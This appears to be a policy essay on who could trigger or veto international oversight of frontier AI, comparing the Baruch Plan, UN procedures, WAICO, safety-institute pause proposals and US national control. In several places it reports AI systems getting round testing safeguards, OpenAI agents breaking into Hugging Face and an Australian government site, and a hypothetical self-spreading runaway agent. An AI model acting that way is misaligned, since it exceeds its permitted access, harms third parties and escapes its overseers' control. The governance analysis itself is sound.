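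Soviet testimony supports this account. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents from the University of Maryland Digital Archive, includes a note that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Oppenheimer considered the American side partly responsible, and described the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (quoted in Summerscales, *The Race to Nonproliferation*, 2026).

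Zaidi and Dafoe go further and call the veto strategically irrelevant. They cite Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, who argued in 1946 that once a state had broken the treaty, the others could take any action they thought necessary, including war, whatever the Council decided. If they are right, Baruch risked an agreement by insisting on removing the veto, which would have made no practical difference.

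Wallace's argument applies to punishment but not to the trigger. States can impose sanctions without the Council, but they cannot inspect a site without the host's consent unless they use force. They may also need the inspection to find out whether there is a violation. In an AI treaty, a veto over inspections would therefore do more damage than a veto over punishment.

The Baruch Plan is weak evidence on whether powerful states would accept oversight they cannot block, because Stalin would probably have rejected any plan that stopped him from building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical proposals can win serious official support when a technology looks dangerous enough, but that this support is fragile and a workable agreement is hard to reach even when negotiators are willing to compromise. They draw no conclusion about whether an AI body should have a veto, and they expect history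 to offer only "circumscribed lessons".

Several differences between the two technologies explain their caution. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. More nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can be sure of striking back, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI. AI developments are also harder to detect from outside than nuclear ones, which makes inspections more important and a veto over them more harmful. More encouragingly, Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had less directly opposed interests.

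### The General Assembly's responses to a veto

After the Soviet veto of 1948, the General Assembly approved the majority's atomic plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. The resolution was not binding, and Wu thinks it was more useful as propaganda than as a basis for cooperation. The Assembly has since adopted two general procedures for dealing with a veto, but neither allows it to make binding decisions.

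The older is Uniting for Peace, General Assembly resolution 377 A (V) of November 1950. It applies when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Security Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. The Assembly can then take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures, including armed force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If the Assembly is not in session, any nine members of the Council or a majority of UN members can call an emergency special session. The Council's request is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. In February 2022 the Council called such a session on Ukraine although Russia voted against it.

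The newer procedure, resolution 76/262 of April 2022, needs no request. After any veto in the Council, the president of the Assembly must convene a debate within ten working days, unless the Assembly is already meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. The permanent member that cast the veto cannot stop the debate. But the rule applies only after a veto is cast, so a permanent member can avoid the debate if its threat of a veto makes others drop the draft.

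Suppose the Council tried to order an inspection of a secret training run and a permanent member vetoed the order. The Assembly would debate the case within about two weeks. It could call on the host to admit inspectors and recommend that other states stop selling the host chips. The host could refuse, and each of the other states would decide whether to follow the recommendation.

A separate treaty could give such a vote more force. Its parties might agree in advance to suspend chip exports to any state that two thirds of the Assembly had asked to accept an inspection. The treaty would then bind them, and no permanent member could release them with a veto. The suspected state would still control access to the site.

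### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 20 states and the president of the European Commission asked for a new way to bring governments together over AI. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), appeared on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. It refers to recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It asks companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents.

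The third request concerns the trigger. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability whose crossing is meant to set off a duty or a response. The statement leaves open most of what would decide whether a powerful state could block that response:

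- **Who sets the threshold.** States could write it into a treaty, where it would be hard to change, or let the institution set it. A state that disliked oversight could then press for a threshold that no model would reach for years.
- **Who declares it crossed.** The independent evaluators would probably know first, but the statement does not say that they must tell the institution. If only the developer's home government can make the declaration, it can block the meeting by staying silent.
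- **Who convenes the states.** It could be the head of the institution, any member, or a majority. A rule that requires a vote gives states another chance to block the case.
- **Whether anyone may refuse.** A state might object to the meeting, stay away from it, or attend and withhold the test results.

The statement also does not specify what governments could decide once they met. If they could only talk, the institution would add little to what the General Assembly can already do after a veto, except that it could act earlier and with better information.

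Another difficulty is that testing before deployment takes place after a company has trained the model, when the company may already be using it internally. A meeting called on the basis of such tests could restrict the model's release but not prevent its creation.

The signatories include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, whose government rejects global control of AI, had not signed by the following day, nor had China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. Russia is not on the list either, so no permanent member of the Security Council was among the initial signatories. Stanciuc counts 21 countries and the Finnish text counts 20, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister signed separately.

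The Finnish text invites leaders of other countries to sign it. Stanciuc also reports that in the same week the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

### Letting AI institutes order a pause

A capability threshold could also trigger action by technical experts, without a meeting of governments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes this in its Conditional AI Safety Treaty of March 2025. The treaty would rely on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models.

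The institutes would choose a compute threshold for training and revise it over time. A developer training a model above the threshold would have to let an institute or another public body examine the model, including its inner workings, at intervals during development. If the institutes concluded that the model posed an unacceptable risk, development would have to stop until the risk was acceptable. An international laboratory would not be exempt.

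This removes the vote of a political council, where a government can protect its own companies. Governments would still keep much of their power. The paper's summary gives the institutes authority to pause development, but the detailed recommendations make the member states responsible for carrying out the pause. The proposal does not say what the institutes could do if the United States declined to stop an American company.

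The home government could also control the evidence. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction, because these tests need security clearance and deep access. The other institutes would then have to accept the home institute's results. If the home government influenced its institute, it could block the trigger without a formal veto.

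The recommendations also contain no rule for disagreement among institutes. As an illustration, suppose there are seven institutes, the number the paper lists for early 2025, and that they judge independently. Each has an 80 percent chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 5 percent chance of wrongly condemning an acceptable one. The voting rule then changes the outcome a great deal.

| Institutes needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing an acceptable model |
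| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | More than 99.9% | 30% |
| Four of seven | 97% | Less than 0.1% |
| All seven | 21% | Almost zero |

If all seven must agree, each has a veto, and most dangerous models get through. If one is enough, a single institute could repeatedly stop a foreign competitor's work. A majority rule limits both problems, but only because the calculation assumes that the institutes judge independently. If six institutes rely on the seventh's test results, they will tend to repeat its mistakes, and a majority will be little better than one institute.

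Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would be effective only with both the United States and China. None of the seven institutes on their list is Chinese, so China would have to accept pauses ordered by foreign institutes or first get a Chinese institute added to the list.

### Starting an agency without the leading states

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, both took part in the UN's advisory body on AI. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), they propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that a coalition of willing states could found with scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies, without waiting for the two leading AI states, the United States and China. They call the two countries indispensable in the long run, but say that neither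 should be able to hold the process "hostage" at the outset.

The agency would collect evidence on AI, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build up their regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall want it to build on the existing network of AI institutes, so that states without their own institute could benefit from the network's work.

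Their plan removes a veto over the agency's founding, but it does not settle who could start or stop a case, because it contains no trigger or voting rule. An agency that only collects and shares information could work without either for some time, because its members would have little to block. It would need both to inspect a site or order a pause. If the United States and China had still not joined by then, the agency would have no authority over most frontier developers, and the two countries could demand a veto as a condition of joining.

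Even so, an early start might improve the other states' position, because rules without a veto would already exist and the two countries would have to ask the members to change them. In 1946, by contrast, the strongest state made the proposal, and the others had no working institution of their own to compare it with.

The coalition Chesterman and Hall have in mind includes the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. Of these, only Germany, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates signed the September call. Britain's absence is a particular problem for an agency built on AI institutes, because the British institute is one of the few that have tested leading companies' models before release.

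## The view that all states should decide together

Those who want all states to decide together argue that an AI system trained in one country can harm people in any other, so all governments should help decide when oversight begins. They object to an American or Chinese veto. They also object to the coalition of willing states that Chesterman and Hall propose, because it would leave many governments outside while others write the rules.

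The strongest argument for having all states decide together concerns who a mistake would harm. Starting oversight too readily mostly harms developers and their home countries, but starting it too late can let an accident or a cyberattack hit countries that have no developers. Governments with frontier companies therefore have a reason to wait longer than the rest of the world would like.

In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) say they think only the UN can bring all governments together with AI companies. They expect rules made in small clubs to reflect the power of the few AI producers. They cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no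 major AI computing hub. They also count 118 countries that take no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance.

### Where governments differ

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Governments that agree with him still want different things from taking part in AI governance.

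China mostly talks about access and development. At a UN meeting that same month, it presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, while the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs (TNW, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, citing Reuters). Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to a summary by Caixin Global. None of the three governments asked for inspection powers in these statements.

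In 2025, the leaders of nine states in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China and Russia, declared support for the UN's core role in decisions on AI. They also reserved the right to follow their own priorities and domestic laws, GMT8 Press (2025) reports. India belongs to the organisation, but the text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* does not list it among the nine.

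India also stayed out of China's new AI organisation and did not sign the September 2026 call for control of frontier models. According to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, India has consistently argued that governance must not freeze the gap between countries with advanced AI and the rest. A trigger could freeze that gap if Indian companies needed the leading countries' consent for large training runs, as they would under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. India could therefore want a vote on the rules and still oppose a strong trigger.

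Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed both the founding agreement of China's organisation and the September call, so some of China's partners seem to want more oversight than China has proposed.

### Objections to joint control by the United States and China

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Tribune objects that nobody has said which incidents would warrant a report. The arrangement also gives other countries no way to check what either power does, and the Tribune warns that a dialogue about strategic stability could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone else.

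It urges India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers settle the terms. The definitions matter because they can exclude a case before anyone votes on it. For example, if the two governments defined an incident as an AI attack by one of them on the other, neither would have to report that an American company's AI agents had broken into hospitals in Nigeria.

These objections apply more to rule-making than to the channel. Two nuclear powers can reduce the risk of a misunderstanding between them without asking the other 191 UN members. The Tribune accepts that the channel may help with this. It also says competition for markets may limit collusion between the two and give countries such as India some leverage.

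### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more soon followed, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a report from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not the United States, Japan or any EU country.

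According to the law professor Magliveras (2026), the agreement creates a Secretariat and a Council, which takes the decisions. The Council meets in plenary, and two thirds of all member states must be present, which implies that every member has a seat. Under Article 7, the Council decides by consensus. If it cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", two thirds of the members present and voting can adopt the decision.

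No single member can block a decision permanently, but an objector can delay one, because the Council must first conclude that further efforts to reach agreement are useless. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among the original 29 members. The figure should be 14, since the quorum is 20 and two thirds of 20 is just over 13.

His account mentions no permanent seat, extra vote or veto for China as the host or for the largest contributor. The Council considers geographical balance when it elects its chair. It sets each state's contribution on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, and it may take the state's level of development into account. Companies and individuals may also give money if the Council approves, but only states can vote. Funding and staff can still bring influence that the voting rule does not reflect.

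Magliveras does not describe how members can amend the agreement. If the agreement is easy to amend, a later majority could undo the equal votes by giving some members privileges.

WAICO does little oversight that a member could block. Its functions include matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, training, shared technical standards, coordination of national strategies and support for the UN's work. Article 3 confines it to civilian AI, so a military training run would be outside its remit. Magliveras mentions no article that lets the organisation inspect a site, hear a complaint by one member against another or refer a case to another body. Chinese officials have presented the light obligations as an attraction. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the organisation's plans, includes a promise that membership will not unnecessarily constrain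 any country's AI development.

If a Chinese company lost control of a model, other members could raise the matter in the Council and propose common standards. Magliveras describes no rule that would oblige China to let them see the model. China's acceptance of a body without a formal veto is therefore weak evidence that it would accept inspections it could not block.

WAICO could grow, because its Council may set up subsidiary bodies. Magliveras also thinks the organisation could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. A future testing body might start this way, though it would probably still need a member's consent to enter that member's laboratories.

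The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. By 10 November 2026 it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Magliveras warns that in an organisation of three, two members would make a quorum and one vote could carry a decision. One vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained, because two thirds of two votes, rounded up, is two. If all three voted, any two could outvote the third, even if it were China.

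### The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The Panel assesses research on the risks and benefits of AI, and its reports may inform policy but do not prescribe it.

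The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly two-day meeting of governments, companies, scientists and civil society groups. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, who prepare the programme in consultation with member states. For the first meeting, the co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", so participants exchange views and review the Panel's reports but do not draft treaties. The UN gave it no new money from its regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and help from existing organisations.

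A finding by the Panel does not require anyone to meet or act. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Tribune, the Panel said the incident had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. No government had to respond, and OpenAI did not have to admit anyone from the UN. The next Dialogue was scheduled for May 2027, ten months after the breach.

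Camelli and de Mooij want governments to use the first two Dialogues to prepare a roadmap with several annexes. One annex would set out common tests for frontier models, shared categories of risk and "disclosure thresholds". Such a threshold could work as a trigger if it required a company to report a dangerous test result and required governments to respond. But governments are meant to negotiate the roadmap, and the Dialogue is not a forum for negotiation, so the Assembly would have to change the Dialogue's mandate or hold the talks elsewhere.

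### One objector or two thirds

Requiring consensus among all states would give every state the kind of veto that critics object to in the Security Council. The World Trade Organization (WTO) decides by consensus, and Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making* states that any of the WTO's 166 members therefore has a veto.

In February 2024, 123 WTO members agreed on a text to make foreign investment easier. Developing countries, including Brazil, Nigeria and China, had begun the talks, but India has opposed adding the text to the WTO's rules, according to the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore. A two-thirds majority would have been only 111 members. Equal vetoes protected India at the expense of other developing countries, so they do not reliably help weaker states as a group.

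The consensus rule is also hard to remove, because every WTO member would have to accept a change to the decision-making article. South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) sorts members' ideas for reform into four groups. One group, which includes proposals from Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China, would change how members practise consensus without amending the treaty.

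If an AI body needed every member's agreement to act, each member would have the blocking power that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China. Even a small state could hold up an inspection until it got a loan or a trade deal.

Majority voting removes the single objector. The figures below assume that every member votes, and the last row describes an imagined body.

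| Body and rule | Votes needed to pass | Smallest group that can block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WTO, consensus | No objection | 1 of 166 |
| WAICO with 38 members, two thirds | 26 | 13 |
| A body of all 193 UN members, two thirds | 129 | 65 |

In the body of 193, the 150 or more countries without a major AI computing hub could start a case against the wishes of every country that has one. So could the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, if its more than 130 members voted together. The argument about who bears the consequences of a mistake then applies in reverse. Governments without frontier developers would lose little immediately from a halt, so they might start oversight too readily, or threaten it to get cheaper access to models.

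Developing countries would often split, as they have over WAICO and the September call. The United States and China could each offer trade, chips or loans to win the 65 votes needed to block a case. A majority rule makes it harder for a great power to block cases, but not impossible.

Weighted votes could give the producers more protection. But developing countries resisted weighted voting in international organisations in the 1960s and 1970s, as Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes.

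### Legitimacy and compliance

Supporters reply that technical competence is not enough when a decision affects everyone. *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a post on the German international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog, argues that equal votes would give developing countries leverage and keep technologically advanced states from dominating AI governance. It proposes a version of WAICO with binding safety standards and compliance monitoring, which go well beyond the functions Magliveras finds in the signed agreement.

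Equal votes for states are a poor measure of what the world's people want. Dominica, with about 70,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in WAICO as China, with 1.4 billion. In a body of all UN members, the 129 least populous states could form a two-thirds majority while representing less than a tenth of the world's population. Legitimacy is a stronger argument for letting states help write the rules than for giving them an equal vote on each case.

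Supporters also reply that including more countries would improve compliance. The Völkerrechtsblog post predicts that if rules cover only some countries, developers will move towards the weakest jurisdiction. A government that helped write a rule may also be more willing to enforce it against a data centre in its territory. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40 percent, but they still cover a large area where a developer could otherwise look for a lenient host. However, most of these countries have limited AI capabilities, and their compliance would not restrain the American companies that lead the field.

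The post cites civil aviation as a case of wide compliance without sanctions. Nearly every state has adopted the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards, and a state that departs from one has to notify the organisation. Notification works well when other states can see the departure. A government hiding a training run would not report it, so AI oversight would still need a way to start an inspection without that government's cooperation.

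The post acknowledges that states with different interests often deadlock. It suggests that all states first agree on a framework convention and add more demanding protocols later. A facility for testing frontier models could have its own protocol and voting rule. That would let willing states move ahead, but a country that stayed out might have no say in when the tests began.

Equality could also mean that every state has the same right to start a case. Any member could request an inspection by presenting evidence, and the inspection would go ahead unless two thirds of members voted to stop it. In a body of 193, Kenya could then start a case against an American or Chinese developer without winning anyone's support. The United States and China together would need 127 other votes to stop the inspection. This rule would invite nuisance complaints, so the treaty would have to set a standard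 of evidence and limit how often each state could request an inspection.

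## The view that no international body should hold a trigger

Some governments, most importantly the United States, would rather keep oversight of AI at home. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said his country "totally rejects global governance of artificial intelligence", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

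The best argument for national control is accountability. Voters can remove an elected government that ignores a dangerous model or bans a harmless one, but they can't remove the board of an international agency. A government can also enforce its decisions, because its police can enter a data centre without another state's permission. The accountability argument is weaker for people abroad, who have no vote in American elections, and for China, where voters can't remove the national government.

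Supporters also fear that rivals would turn a global body against whichever state leads in AI. In November 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft resolution against the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian state media report, reports that Western countries were among the opponents and that the full Assembly would consider the draft in December.

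The resolution would not bind anyone, and it concerns access to AI more than oversight. Still, the vote suggests that a rival can assemble a majority against the West on AI. A two-thirds rule would have stopped the draft, which won 58 percent of the votes cast for or against. A veto would also protect the leading state, so fear of being outvoted is no reason for the United States to reject a body in which it has a veto.

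A third argument is that binding controls would slow useful work in countries that obey them and leave rivals free to continue. Clément Delangue co-founded Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. He has said the company relied on a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. No treaty imposed those restrictions, but a treaty limit on models with hacking skills could hamper defenders in the same way.

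Fear of falling behind rivals is a better argument against restraining one country alone than against an international trigger. If the US government alone can pause American developers, a pause would leave Chinese developers free to continue. A government that values its lead also has a reason not to order a pause. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead.

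### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Security Council's presidency that month and called a high-level meeting on AI and international security, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The Council had already discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the 2025 meeting.

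Kratsios held to that position in 2026, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for ...". Trump had proposed a day earlier that "superintelligence" replace "artificial intelligence" as the name for the technology. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also quotes Kratsios as saying that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf". He told other governments to do the same for their own people.

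Kratsios wanted the Council to share best practices so that countries could build their own expertise. But he said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. That worry may explain why he objected even in a forum where the United States has a veto. The veto can block the Council's binding decisions but not its meetings, which can lead to common definitions and standards that foreign regulators then apply to American companies.

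The heads of the two leading American AI companies asked for more than Kratsios offered. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments had to help shape them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists his requests:

- common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are
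- fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents
- secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts can share news of threats

Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for common testing standards, and for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he also wanted serious safety incidents to be reported internationally. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

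Governments could meet most of these requests without giving an international body the power to open a case. Verification is harder to fit into the American position, because someone has to decide when a state's claims need checking. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, went further and called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Licensing would change the default outcome, because a developer would have to wait for a regulator's approval, although that regulator could still be a national one.

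The other four permanent members also disagreed with one another. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Barrot compared the moment with the start of the atomic age. He urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments had to ensure that AI was safe and AI companies were transparent. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20, a forum that works by agreement among governments and has no inspectors.

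China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based system of global governance, with technical standards and emergency response, to be built as soon as possible, according to the Russian technology site CNews. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that he also accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". If Fu meant that every decision would require consensus, China could block any case against a Chinese company, and his position may be closer to the American one than it sounds.

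Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, was closer to Kratsios on who should control the technology. He said that states decide nationally how humans keep control of AI, and that international dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, he also objected to the Council as a venue, saying that Western countries dominate it and that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats. He preferred specialised UN forums, including one on information security and an expert group on autonomous weapons that had adopted a report by consensus earlier that month. Russia can veto Council decisions, and it could still block decisions in a forum that requires consensus. Moving to such a forum would also keep AI away from the one UN body that can impose binding sanctions.

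Some states without a permanent seat wanted more from the Council or a larger part in writing the rules. Liberia's ambassador said that any technology affecting war and sovereignty was within the Council's responsibilities. According to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo said that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in shaping. RMF24's Polish radio report *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* notes that the meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development.

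### National substitutes for a trigger

Kratsios told the Council that the US government had worked with frontier companies to test new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of security flaws, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. Trump said the Department of Justice would watch AI closely, and he has argued that the country needs no new laws specific to AI.

But prosecutors usually step in after someone has broken a law, and existing law fits some AI accidents badly. The main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone at the company intended it. The victim could sue for negligence, but a lawsuit is slow and would not give officials early access to the model.

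The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on auditors. Whether an audit can trigger further oversight depends on who receives the auditor's report. If it goes only to the company's board, the company decides whether to tell the government about a dangerous result. If it goes to a federal office, officials could use whatever legal powers they have, though the company could still leave the accord. In neither case would a foreign government automatically see the findings.

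Export controls are a stronger power, because the government can impose them against a company's wishes and punish violations. The American government reportedly used them on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Under American export law, the Commerce Department can write to a single company and immediately require a licence to export a product. The company can't export the product until officials approve, so they can block exports by delaying. Courts have little power to review the decision.

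These controls are poorly suited to safety. They can keep a model from foreign customers, and sometimes from foreign employees in the United States, but they don't stop the company from training a more dangerous model or selling it to Americans. Officials can also use them for strategic reasons that have little to do with accidents.

Other countries bear many of the consequences of American decisions about AI. The previous American administration wrote a "diffusion framework" that restricted AI exports and, in Kratsios's words, put partners such as India in a "second tier". Trump repealed it. India had no vote on either decision, so even without an international trigger, it did not control its own access to AI.

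### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The American government also accepts some coordination with other countries. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that the administration was talking with allies about joint responses to certain security threats but opposed working through international governing bodies (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). The incident channel with China, announced on 25 September after Xi Jinping's visit, extends this approach to a rival.

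The channel is bilateral, so a company, a UN scientist or a third country that discovers a danger would have to persuade the US or Chinese government to raise it. Before the summit, the two sides had discussed covering AI incidents "that rise to a national security level", according to *AI leaders to brief UN*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If each government judges for itself what reaches that level, it can keep an embarrassing incident out of the channel.

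The Reuters account describes a notification system and mentions no duty to reply. Such a duty matters most when relations are bad, because a government may then refuse to use a channel that already exists. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China had declined its request for a call between the two countries' defence ministers.

A treaty could impose a firmer duty. Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must warn other countries if a significant radioactive release may reach them. It must also respond promptly to their requests for further information, as far as reasonably practicable. The convention does not let anyone order an inspection. A similar treaty on AI incidents would fit the view that no international body should hold a trigger, and it could cover far more countries than the American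 and Chinese channel.

The "Super Intelligence Dialogue", announced with the channel, has a broader purpose than the channel itself. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November 2026. They could use the talks to agree on what counts as an incident, though either government can block agreement.

### Harm that crosses borders

The main objection to national control is that it does not protect a country from disasters that begin elsewhere. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a critique of an earlier statement by Kratsios, gives three examples: a pandemic caused by a biological weapon that someone abroad made with AI's help, a self-replicating cyberthreat, and a war between the United States and China over the race to superintelligence. Bengio told the Council that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone".

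A milder case had already occurred in mid-2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Reports date the break-in to June or 18 July, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, at least seven weeks later. Neither American law nor a channel between Washington and Beijing had given Australia a prompt warning.

Supporters of national control can reply that a better notification rule would have solved Australia's problem. Every data centre is in some state's territory, and that state can shut it down faster than an international board can meet. Governments already cooperate this way against hackers. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires each party to keep a contact point open day and night for urgent requests, and each country's police then act under national law. The United States and Australia are parties to it, but China and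 Russia are not.

This reply is convincing when the home government wants to stop the harm. An American administration would gain nothing from a runaway agent in Australian hospitals, and it would probably act on a warning. The reply is less convincing if copies of the agent have spread to data centres in twenty countries, because the last copy won't stop until the slowest government acts. A prompt warning after the release of an engineered virus could save lives but would not prevent the outbreak.

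National law does not help other states if a government runs the dangerous project itself or wants the advantage a company's project would bring. Another state could send a notice through every available channel and receive only a denial. It could not ask for an inspection, because no body would have the power to order one. Trying to disable the project by force could start the war that Nonzero describes.

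## Would powerful states join a body they cannot block?

Supporters of a veto predict that the United States and China would not join an AI body that lacked one. Critics think the two could accept being outvoted, or that other states could make staying out unattractive. Political scientists have theories about when states give up control of an institution, and governments have argued over the same question in negotiations on war, money, nuclear tests and chemical weapons.

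### Why states bargain over control

In 2001, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, tried to explain why international bodies have such different rules. They assume that states design institutions to serve their own interests and are risk-averse, so a state will give something up to avoid a bad surprise. Three of their sixteen conjectures concern control:

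- As the number of members grows, each has less control. States accept this because they also gain when nobody else can block a decision.
- States that contribute more, or whose behaviour matters more to success, get more control. The others grant it to secure their participation, as the United Nations did with the permanent members.
- When states are unsure what will happen, each wants more power to block bad outcomes. A veto works as insurance.

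The second and third conjectures favour giving the United States and China a veto, since an AI body would depend on both countries and nobody knows what it might try to stop in five years. The first conjecture counts against a veto if the body has many members.

A state can also protect itself with an escape clause or a right to withdraw. Koremenos and colleagues describe an escape clause as a veto that a state holds only for itself, and they point out that a right to withdraw limits how much a state can lose by being outvoted. An AI treaty could let a state opt out of a new training limit without stopping the limit for everyone else. Escape clauses work less well for inspections, because a state with a secret project would use one to keep inspectors out.

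The conjectures fit past cases more easily than they predict new ones. If a powerful state joins without a veto, one can always say afterwards that it had little to lose. They also don't specify how much uncertainty a state will tolerate before it refuses to join. But the paper does contain a warning about offering vetoes to get states to join. Germany and Japan still have no permanent seats on the UN Security Council because of a decision made in 1944–45, and a veto for today's AI leaders could likewise outlast their lead.

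### How strong states get the agreement they want

Koremenos and colleagues expect states to gain from the institutions they belong to, at least in the long run. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, objects that such theories neglect power, because an institution can benefit those who impose it and harm others. His main examples are domestic. A majority can create a government agency that hurts a minority, and the minority can't escape without leaving the country. States can refuse to sign a treaty, so one might expect them never to join one that leaves them worse off.

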